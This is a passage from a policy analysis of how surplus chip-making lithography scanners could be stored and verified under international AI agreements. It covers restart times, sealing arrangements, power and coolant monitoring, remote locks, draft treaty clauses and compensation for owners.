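That is consistent with the earlier assumption that scanners are in use about 75 per cent of the time. But TrendForce calls the 44 per cent a cut in peak power, and if the system also saves energy during exposure, the calculation doesn't work. TSMC says production capacity holds steady, so the scanners evidently return from this mode quickly. It has not published how long this takes, and a pause between batches of wafers is weak evidence of how scanners would restart after months under seal.

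GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker, had a better opportunity to test long storage. When it abandoned its 7-nanometre process in August 2018, it already had two EUV scanners at its factory in Malta, New York. IEEE Spectrum's *GlobalFoundries Halts 7-Nanometer Chip Development* confirms at least one. The company told reporters that it had not decided what to do with them and would consult ASML. AnandTech's *What's Next for GlobalFoundries?* commented that EUV scanners need special treatment, so keeping them without heavy use might be a bad idea. That was a journalist's judgement, but it is consistent with the continuous care an idle EUV machine needs. The case shows that a chipmaker can end up with surplus EUV scanners for ordinary business reasons, but it gives no evidence on restarting them.

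After an earthquake struck Taiwan on 3 April 2024, TSMC recovered more than 70 per cent of its tools within ten hours and all of them by the end of the third day (TSMC, 2024). Chen and Lin (2024) reported in *TSMC to recognize earthquake damage losses of NT$3 billion in 2Q24* that the ten-hour figure was above 80 per cent in newer factories such as Fab 18, which has EUV scanners. TSMC said that its EUV scanners were undamaged. Rogelberg (2024) reported in Fortune that staff were back at work within hours.

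Lithography machines may have been among the last to recover. Wccftech's *TSMC Keeps 2024 Revenue Guidance Unchanged After Taiwan Earthquake* (2024) cites unnamed industry insiders who say these machines take longer to calibrate because the work needs tools from suppliers. If TSMC's account is right, even they recovered within three days. But the power never failed, so pumps, heaters and cooling could keep running. The three-day figure therefore applies to a powered machine recovering from a shock, and a drained one would need longer. "Recovered" may also mean only that a tool was running again. TSMC put its losses at about NT$3 billion ($92 million) after insurance, mainly for scrapped wafers and materials.

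Samsung's factory in Austin, Texas, lost power during the winter storm of February 2021 and took about six weeks to return to near-normal production. The plant used older processes that do not need EUV, so its recovery is evidence about DUV scanners at most. The six weeks also included restoring clean air, water, furnaces and hundreds of other machines, so the scanners may have been ready well before the end. Six weeks is therefore a rough upper limit for restarting DUV scanners after an unplanned shutdown.

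### Dependence on ASML

ASML has around 10,000 customer support employees, who work around the clock to keep its machines running. The American Enterprise Institute reports that immersion scanners need specialised maintenance about every six months, which ASML often carries out on site in China. A scanner stored for five years would miss about ten of these visits. It would need less maintenance than a working scanner, because much of the wear comes from use, but someone would have to inspect it before restarting it.

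Parts are the bigger worry. An EUV scanner has about 100,000 of them. If each has a small, independent chance q of failing in storage, the chance that none fails is

(1 − q)^100,000.

Even if q is only one in 100,000, the chance that no part has failed is 37 per cent. A crew should therefore expect to find at least one bad part, though many failures would be trivial. With ASML's help, it could have a replacement within days. Without that help, a failed cable might stop the machine for a few days, and a failed mirror could keep it out of use indefinitely. ASML itself makes only about 15 per cent of the machine, according to VerWey, so an owner cut off from ASML would also have to buy directly from suppliers such as Zeiss and Trumpf, whose governments might block the sales.

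An owner with many stored scanners could also use some of them for parts, for example by stripping two of ten machines to repair the other eight. It would regain less capacity but get its first machines running sooner. In the earlier example, a single EUV scanner could print 29 per cent of a ten-million-chip cap, so others would have to worry about the first restart, well before all the machines were running.

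Software gives ASML more direct control. The OECD's *ASML Can Remotely Disable EUV Lithography to Cripple TSMC* (2024), an entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards, collects press reports from May 2024 that ASML could remotely shut down TSMC's EUV scanners if China invaded Taiwan. The reports relied on unnamed sources and, even if accurate, don't establish whether a remote shutdown would work on a scanner that its owner had disconnected from the network. Engineers restarting a machine may also need ASML's diagnostic software and calibration routines, which an owner could copy in advance but might struggle to use without training.

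A bill introduced by 15 members of Congress would use this dependence against China by banning both sales and servicing of immersion scanners there. The institute supports restrictions on servicing and warns that China's existing machines could otherwise keep running indefinitely, but it does not estimate how soon they would fail without ASML. It also notes that Chinese engineers have reportedly built their own tools for making 7-nanometre chips on ASML's older equipment, which suggests that they could do some of the maintenance too. Losing service would therefore probably delay a restart of immersion scanners, perhaps by weeks or a few months, but it might prevent a restart of EUV scanners.

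Even if ASML supported a large restart, the number of engineers it had would also limit how fast the work could go. If each of the 147 excess scanners in the earlier example needed a crew for three weeks, 20 crews would take about 22 weeks to restart them all. An owner that had kept some scanners running would have its own practiced crews, just as Iran's technicians gained experience on the centrifuges they were allowed to operate.

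### Estimated restart times

The time ranges below start at the decision to restart and assume that plans, crews and parts are ready and that ASML helps. Normal production here means that wafers are within the usual limits of the process. Finishing the chips takes months more. Machines stored for several years would take longer to restart, but how much longer is unknown.

The rows for waiting and powered-down scanners are based on how the parts behave and, loosely, on the Taiwan earthquake. The drained row is the sum of the times for each step. The estimate for crated EUV machines includes one to four weeks for transport, six to twelve for assembly, two to four for vacuum, source and alignment, two to six for calibration and acceptance, and two to eight for requalification. The steps through acceptance total 11 to 26 weeks, a range that includes Intel's 21 weeks from shipment to acceptance.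 The crated row for immersion DUV has no comparable figure to check it against and is the least certain.

| State (all times are estimates) | EUV, first exposure | EUV, normal production | Immersion DUV, first exposure | Immersion DUV, normal production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powered and waiting | Minutes to hours | Up to a day | Minutes to hours | Up to a day |
| Powered down in place | 2–7 days | 1–3 weeks | 1–3 days | 1–2 weeks |
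| Drained and purged in place | 1–3 weeks | 2½–8 weeks | 5–10 days | 2–4 weeks |
| Dismantled and crated | 2–5 months | 3–8 months | 1–2 months | 1½–3 months |

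## How scanners could be kept under international seal

A scanner's restart time depends largely on how its owner stores it, so negotiators could choose their safety margin by prescribing a storage method. No treaty body appears to have sealed a scanner, so a scheme would have to draw on nuclear practice, engineering judgement and, to a lesser extent, recent draft agreements on AI.

### Four arrangements

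An owner could leave the scanner in the factory under seal, leave it there but hand over one essential module, crate the whole machine and send it to a monitored store, or scrap it.

| Arrangement | What inspectors seal | How they would detect use | EUV restart time (estimate) | Cost to owner besides lost output | Who must cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed in place | Wafer and mask ports, panels, valves | Broken seals, cameras, power readings | 1–3 weeks powered down, 2½–8 weeks drained | Up to about $0.6 million a year in electricity, plus floor space | Owner, inspectors |
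| In place, key module elsewhere | The same, plus the module's container | The same, or the module leaving its store | 2½–8 weeks, plus the module's return | As above, plus removal and refitting | Owner, inspectors, custodian, probably ASML |
| Crated at home | Crates and the store's doors | Crates leaving the store | 3–8 months | Several million dollars to dismantle and reinstall | Owner, inspectors, ASML |
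| Crated abroad | Crates and the store's doors | Crates leaving the store | 3–8 months after the host releases it | The same, plus freight and insurance | Also the host and export licensing authorities |
| Scrapped | Nothing, once they have confirmed destruction | A new scanner arriving | More than a year | $180–200 million for a standard machine | Owner, inspectors, ASML |

Sealing a scanner in place burdens the owner least, but it also gives other governments the least warning if the owner restarts it. An owner needs at least 17 days to bring a drained EUV scanner back to normal production, so if inspectors came only once a month, the owner could finish between visits. With electronic seals that reported every day, other governments would have at least 16 days' warning, or about six if the scanner had been powered down but not drained. An agreement that left scanners in place would therefore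 need to require both draining and daily reports.

Removing the right module from a scanner adds a delay that the owner can't shorten by working faster. In an EUV scanner, the droplet generator is a poor choice because owners keep spares, and taking out Zeiss's mirrors would disturb their alignment and risk contaminating them. Trumpf's drive laser looks like a better choice because it usually stands one floor below the scanner, so a crew could disconnect it without opening the vacuum chamber. The equivalent for immersion scanners is the argon fluoride laser, but it is easier to replace because older DUV scanners use similar ones.

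Inspectors would also have to count spare modules, since

scanners able to run = min(scanner bodies, working modules).

An owner with ten scanners running, ten sealed without their lasers and three spare lasers could restart three.

If an owner broke the agreement, the custodian would presumably keep the module, so this arrangement would help prevent a restart as well as reveal it. But the owner would worry that the custodian might keep the module over an unrelated dispute. A fixed return date could help both sides. If the custodian had to return modules six months after a government gave notice of withdrawal, other governments would know in advance how much warning they would have, and the owner would know when it would get its property back.

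Crating delays a restart longer than any other method that leaves the owner with a working machine. Nobody can run a scanner in a warehouse that has no clean room or suitable utilities, so inspectors only need to check that the crates stay there. Crating also frees floor space, which matters to an owner that is allowed to install a new scanner only after sealing an old one.

If the scanners are stored in their owner's country, the government can seize them and start reinstalling them. Storing them abroad removes that option, but a suitable host is hard to find. The Netherlands has ASML's engineers, but China would be unlikely to trust it. A country without a chip industry would be more neutral but would have few people able to maintain the machines. Export licences are another obstacle. A Chinese company that sent an immersion scanner abroad might find a year later that new Dutch controls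 barred its return. The parties would have to license the return before the scanner left.

Scrapping gives the greatest security, but destroying the 147 excess scanners in the earlier example would cost $26 billion to $29 billion at the reported prices. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would count surplus or broken chips as working until inspectors certified their destruction. A similar rule for scanners would stop an owner from writing off a machine while keeping its optics.

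Even owners may prefer to scrap the oldest scanners and have the money now, because a machine that exposes 160 wafers an hour will be far behind new models after five years under seal.

### Where the seals would go

A scanner needs wafers and masks to print, so seals across the two ports where they enter would reveal ordinary use. Inspectors would also seal the side panels, because a crew could remove one and load wafers by hand. On an EUV machine, they could also seal the hydrogen valve and the path of the laser beam. At ten seals per scanner, 147 scanners would need 1,470 seals, far fewer than the IAEA's 23,000.

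Clean rooms pose problems for seals that nuclear sites mostly don't. Cutting the wire of a metal seal sheds particles. Some adhesives and silicones give off vapours that can settle on optics, and cleaning solvents could loosen a label. Lithography areas have yellow lighting because photoresist reacts to blue and ultraviolet light, so an inspector checking a fibre-optic seal would need a lamp of a safe colour. Electronic seals must not produce sparks near hydrogen lines.

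These problems all look solvable. Inspectors could use electronic seals with reusable loops, clean them before bringing them in, and mount them outside the scanner's cabinet. But nobody appears to have published a test of treaty seals in a chip factory, and a trial on a few idle machines would be a cheap first step.

Some seals will break by accident. If 1 per cent did so each year, 147 scanners would produce about 15 alarms. Inspectors might be able to settle these more easily than they could have in Hall B, because use leaves better evidence in a scanner than in a centrifuge. An EUV source that hits 50,000 droplets a second adds 180 million pulses to its counter in an hour. The owner might reset the counter, but the source also deposits tin on its collector, which would be harder to hide. If inspectors photographed a clean collector before sealing the machine, fresh deposits would show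 that the source had run. They would also need to record the collector's serial number in case someone swapped it. An immersion scanner has no tin, so inspectors would have to rely more on its counter.

ASML could make later models easier to seal. According to Scher and colleagues, the IAEA issues guidelines for designing nuclear facilities that are easy to inspect, which also lowers the cost of compliance. Scanners could similarly have built-in fixing points for seals, separate power meters and a pulse counter that the owner can't alter.

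### Upkeep visits and spare parts

A sealed scanner would eventually be ruined if nobody could open the seals to maintain it. The nitrogen supply and humidity gauges can sit outside the seals, but a crew will sometimes have to go inside. Inspectors would then check the seals, open them, watch the work and fit new ones.

If each of the 147 sealed scanners needed a one-day visit twice a year, which is how often working immersion scanners need maintenance, inspectors would have to make 294 visits a year. Two teams could manage that, a small demand compared with the 130 to 150 inspectors that Iran agreed to accept.

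Deciding what the crew may do once the seals are open is harder. An owner could use maintenance visits to fit new parts, align the stages and leave the scanner almost ready to print. The agreement would need to list the permitted work, such as drying pipes, replacing perished hoses and checking for leaks, and would normally forbid starting the light source. The owner would object that it can't tell whether an untested source still works. A short test every two years, with inspectors present and no wafers in the machine, might satisfy the owner, but fixing faults early would also make a later restart quicker.

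Owners will also want to take spare parts from sealed scanners, as Iran did with its stored centrifuges. Iran could take one stored centrifuge for each confirmed failure, and the same rule would work for scanner modules. The crew would take a good part from a sealed scanner and put the failed one in its place, so every sealed scanner would still have a complete set. Inspectors can't track 100,000 parts per scanner, but they could number the 12 that matter most. A list covering 147 scanners would have 1,764 entries, far fewer than the number of centrifuges in Hall B. Replacements should match the failed part exactly, or an owner could speed up a running scanner with a better laser from a sealed one.

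The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is stricter about chips. It would ban salvaging components from surplus hardware unless the treaty's technical body agreed. This rule would be harsh for scanners, since suppliers eventually stop making parts for old models. Other governments also have little reason to object to swapping failed parts for working ones from sealed scanners, because each swap makes the sealed scanner slower to restart.

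### Cameras and trade secrets

Chipmakers hide their yields, factory layouts and process steps from each other. A camera monitoring a sealed scanner might also record nearby machines and passing wafers. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* warns that inspecting chip-making machines directly could disrupt work and raise information-security concerns. It also lists milder measures for advanced factories, including declared inventories of the machines, searches for undeclared ones and monitoring of what enters and leaves.

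Gate monitoring has a strong precedent in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which let inspectors watch the perimeters of former missile factories for 13 years. Scher and colleagues note that inspectors could weigh vehicles leaving the site and X-ray some of them, but could not enter the site. Nobody could smuggle a 180-tonne EUV scanner past such a gate, but inspectors there couldn't tell whether a sealed scanner inside the factory was running.

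For a scanner sealed in place, the simplest way to keep the camera from recording the plant's secrets is to put an opaque screen around both the machine and the camera. The images would then show only the scanner. They could stay on site in encrypted form, and inspectors could review them with the owner present. This is much less of a problem for crated scanners, because a warehouse contains few secrets.

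Governments already put permanent inspectors in private businesses. American regulators keep two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant, and American meat plants can't slaughter animals without government inspectors present. But those inspectors work for the companies' own government. Foreign inspectors pose a greater risk to a chipmaker because they might pass what they learn to a competitor.

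### Power, gas and network readings

Inspectors could check the seals against the scanner's use of power, gas and water. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests a similar check for AI chips, in which inspectors could monitor power draw and cooling to confirm that an operator had unplugged them, as long as the inspectors knew about any backup generators.

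Each sealed scanner would need its own electricity meter, because readings for a whole factory are too coarse to show whether one scanner is running. Barnett and colleagues think satellite images and electricity monitoring can already verify that an entire chip factory has shut down. But if a factory draws 100 megawatts, an EUV scanner using one megawatt accounts for only 1 per cent of that, which could be indistinguishable from normal variation.

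The meter also has to record often. If inspectors saw only a monthly total, and an owner could hide 1 per cent of a working scanner's consumption in it, the owner could run the scanner for 7.3 hours a month. At the speed and yield assumed earlier, that is enough to print about 80 wafers, or 3,200 chips. Readings taken every minute would immediately show the jump from a few kilowatts to a megawatt.

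An owner might run a second cable that bypasses the meter, but inspectors could still detect the extra power from the cooling water, since nearly all the electricity turns into heat. If the water warms by ten degrees, removing a megawatt of heat takes about 24 litres a second. The EUV source also needs a steady supply of hydrogen, so a closed and sealed hydrogen valve is good evidence that it isn't running. These checks are weaker for immersion scanners, which use less power and no hydrogen.

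Network readings are the weakest evidence that a scanner is idle. A working scanner normally exchanges data with the factory's control system, so traffic from a sealed scanner would be suspicious, but an owner could cheat by running the machine offline.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and co-authors, defines a verification layer as a set of similar mechanisms that can do all the verification on its own. Power readings don't meet that definition, because a meter reads zero whether the scanner is idle or has been removed. Power readings combined with gate monitoring come close to meeting it.

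Stacking layers helps most when they fail for different reasons. If a violation has chances m₁, m₂ and m₃ of escaping three independent layers, its chance of escaping all of them is

m₁ × m₂ × m₃.

Three layers that each miss one violation in ten would together miss one in a thousand if they failed independently. But an owner that controls the building may be able to defeat several layers at once, and they would then miss a much larger share of violations.

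### Remote disabling

ASML may already be able to keep scanners switched off. Reports in May 2024 that it could shut down TSMC's EUV scanners trace back to a Bloomberg story, which the South China Morning Post also ran as *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment*. After American officials raised the subject privately, ASML assured Dutch officials that it could do this, according to NL Times' *ASML can remotely disable chip machines if China invades Taiwan* (2024).

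Neither company has confirmed the story, and both declined to comment publicly, insideHPC (2024) reported. Data Center Dynamics noted that nobody had disclosed how the shutdown would work, and repeated a belief that ASML had added the switch during routine servicing. Evertiq's *ASML* suggested that a switch might be unnecessary, because the machines would stop without the technicians who maintain them.

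If the switch exists, ASML could use it from the Netherlands to turn off the excess scanners, without anyone visiting the factories to seal them. But inspectors would have no way to confirm that a secret mechanism had worked, or that an owner hadn't found a way round it.

Owners and their governments have other reasons to refuse. Whoever controls the switch could use it in a trade dispute or a war that had nothing to do with AI chips. A hacker might be able to shut down factories that were obeying the agreement. China would have to accept that a company under Dutch law, and under heavy American pressure, could turn off scanners in China. Even a friendly government might dislike depending on a foreign company's goodwill.

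A more acceptable lock would have a published design and require codes from two parties, such as the owner's government and the treaty's inspectors, before a sealed scanner could start. Scher and colleagues include a comparable mechanism for chips, which would let the treaty's governing council disable them remotely when inspectors can't verify compliance. It would be safer to fit such locks only to sealed scanners, where a fault would leave an idle machine idle rather than stop a factory. Inspectors would still need the seals, because only the seals would show them that nobody had bypassed the lock.

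### Chip factories in draft treaties

Proposals for AI agreements cover chips much more thoroughly than the machines that make them. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, six track chip production, three include inspections of chip factories and two restrict exports of chip-making equipment. Neither of the two proposals with production caps includes factory inspections. The comparison may understate how much the draft by Scher and colleagues covers, since that draft requires monitoring of chip factories but leaves the methods to an unwritten annex.

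Article VI of that draft comes closest to a legal basis for sealed storage. It would halt AI chip production at any factory that inspectors couldn't monitor. Its definition of chip-making equipment includes lithography machines, along with equipment for etching, testing and packaging. Parties could normally transfer AI chips to each other, but they could transfer the equipment only with the consent of an Executive Council whose first members would be the United States and China. The rule for equipment is stricter because AI chips last only a few years, while a country that built up a chip industry and then left the agreement could keep producing them for much longer.

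The yearly production limits in the same article are meant to prevent "accumulation of excess chip production capacity". But a factory that makes half as many AI chips still has all its scanners, and could double its output soon after its country left the agreement. Sealing the excess scanners would take that spare capacity out of use.

Two clauses of the draft would have to change before scanners could be stored under seal. The first ends monitoring once inspectors have overseen a factory's closure or conversion, but the scanners might still be inside and would need monitoring for as long as they could work. The second, on transfers, also covers moves within a country, so an owner might need approval from both Washington and Beijing to take a scanner into storage, and again to bring it back. Negotiators could solve this by approving both moves when they agree to the storage.

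The wording for sealed scanners could come from Article VII, which covers AI chips. If inspectors can't be sure what the chips are doing, the operator must power them off, and inspectors must continually verify that they stay off.

Researchers disagree about how ready factory inspections are. Scher and Thiergart rated their feasibility as high and thought they could begin in under a year, while tracking components such as EUV scanners would take one to three years. Barnett, Scher and colleagues later rated factory inspections as only medium, meaning they still need significant work. The two scales differ, and Scher and Thiergart assumed strong political support, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes physical inspection as deployable today but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. Seals could help by covering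 the time between visits.

Inspectors can't tell from the seals on some scanners what the others are printing. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests drawing on the few companies that make advanced chips, which can see much of their customers' designs, and on independent analysts, who can take finished chips apart. The paper intends this evidence for catching forbidden improvements in chips, but it would also help inspectors tell AI processors from phone processors.

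Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking chip-making equipment would become more useful as dangerous AI needed less computing power. They also caution that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, which they did not study, may be harder than the technical ones. That seems likely for seals in private factories.

### Who would hold the seals

No equivalent of the IAEA exists for chips. The IAEA has the seals, the laboratories and the experience, but its job is to safeguard nuclear material, so its member states would have to give it a new mandate and more money before it could seal scanners. It might more easily license its seal designs and train another body's staff.

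The draft by Scher and colleagues would create a Coalition Technical Body. Seals on scanners would fit in its division for chip tracking and "manufacturing safeguards". The body's weakness is that any member of the Executive Council could veto its decisions. Challenge inspections, which are visits to suspicious sites at another party's request, also need the Council's approval by consensus. Read on its own, Article III would seem to let the United States or China block an inspection of its own factories.

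Double sealing would solve some of these problems. Each side would attach its own seal to the same scanner and read it without asking anyone's permission. To cheat, an owner would have to defeat seals designed by two rival governments, and neither government would have to trust the other's report. American and Soviet arms treaties similarly had each party verify the other's compliance. The draft also supports separate checks by the United States and China.

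Taiwan makes double sealing difficult. TSMC's scanners would be among the most important to monitor, and Taiwan is unlikely to welcome inspectors sent by Beijing. Nuclear inspections there offer a useful precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for AI. Staff of an international body would probably have to attach both sets of seals in Taiwan, and China would have to accept their word or be able to read its own seals remotely.

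ASML knows the machines best, but it would make a poor custodian because it sells to the owners and answers to the Dutch government. It could supply technicians for maintenance visits while somebody else kept the seals.

### Paying the owners

Sealing a scanner need not change who owns it. The draft by Scher and colleagues would allow large data centres to stay privately owned under monitoring, and the same could apply to scanners. Governments would still need domestic laws to make their companies comply. The United States passed such laws after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances.

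Companies would expect compensation. For chips, the drafters point to the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. Courts would have to decide whether a seal counts as taking property if the owner keeps possession. Many scanners are in Taiwan and South Korea, where the amendment doesn't apply.

One way to set the payment is to treat the seal as a lease:

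yearly payment = price × (cost of capital + 1 ÷ remaining life) + upkeep.

For a $190 million scanner with ten years of life left, a cost of capital of 8 per cent and upkeep of $0.6 million a year, the formula gives about $35 million a year. For 147 scanners, the total would be about $5.1 billion a year. The payments would equal the price of the machines after five and a half years, so governments might do better to buy the scanners outright if the agreement is long. The formula covers only the machine. Chipmakers would also claim for lost profits, which are probably much larger, and ASML might claim for lost service work.

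The draft treaty requires Executive Council members to fund its regular budget. Their contributions would be steadier than the voluntary payments the IAEA depended on in Iran, but the draft doesn't provide for compensation on this scale. If each government had to compensate its own companies, Taiwan and South Korea would pay a large share of the cost of an agreement designed mainly by the United States and China.

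### Distrust of the maker's home government

Companies will resist a limit that doesn't apply to their foreign competitors. In *You can't address AI's risks by banning ASML's exports*, Van Gerven (2026) argued that only international agreements could put meaningful guardrails on AI. He was responding to two writers who wanted ASML to sell its most advanced scanners only to organisations that met tests of legality, safety and democratic control. His argument favours an international scheme over a purely Dutch one, but an international scheme wouldn't make storage any cheaper for the companies that own the scanners.

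China's objections would go deeper, because its chipmakers depend on a supplier whose government has sided with the United States on export controls. FDD's *Congress Targets Advanced Chip-Making Equipment To Stifle Chinese Progress in AI Race* (2026) describes a bill, introduced on 2 April, that would tighten American controls on chip-making equipment and bring Dutch and Japanese rules into line. H.R. 8170, an April document published by the US House of Representatives (2026), contains a finding that equipment makers in adversary countries should not benefit from American or allied technology. The American Enterprise Institute goes further, proposing that if diplomacy fails, Washington should claim authority over Dutch scanners because they contain American parts, such as light sources from Cymer in California.

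A Chinese owner could reasonably fear that ASML would seal its scanners, then lose permission to service them and leave them to decay. The owner would in effect have scrapped the machines without compensation. The agreement could reduce this risk by requiring a stock of spare parts under the same seals, and by letting the owner's engineers do any upkeep that ASML had not done within, say, 60 days. Inspectors would watch the work, whoever did it. Doing this work would teach Chinese engineers more about maintaining the machines, which the United States would dislike, but they have reportedly learned a good deal already.

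American and allied governments, for their part, would worry about hidden scanners. ASML's records show how many of its scanners went to China but not how many Chinese companies have built, so inspectors would also need access to those companies' factories. A hidden scanner would be of limited use without a hidden chip factory to run it in, and Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody can yet build a secret factory able to make frontier AI chips.

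The most difficult objection is about fairness. The American Enterprise Institute puts China's chip capacity at only 1 to 2 per cent of that of the American-led industry. If both sides sealed half their scanners, China would remain just as far behind and would have given up its best chance of catching up. In return, under the draft by Scher and colleagues, it could normally buy AI chips from other members and use them under supervision. Beijing would have to decide whether a supply of monitored foreign chips was worth more than the ability to make its own.
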